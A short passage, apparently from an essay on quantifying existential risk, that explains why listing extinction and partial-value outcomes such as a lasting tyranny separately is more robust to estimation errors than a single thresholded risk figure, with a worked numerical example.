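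The separate entries show the difference between a chance of extinction and a certain but smaller loss. The total alone would hide it. The entries still depend on a benchmark, and on estimates of value that people with different moral views will dispute.

However, errors in those estimates change the result less. If the tyranny would preserve 15% of the best attainable value instead of 5%, its contribution falls from 14.25 points to 12.75. With a 90% threshold, the same correction would cut the reported existential risk from 25% to 10%.
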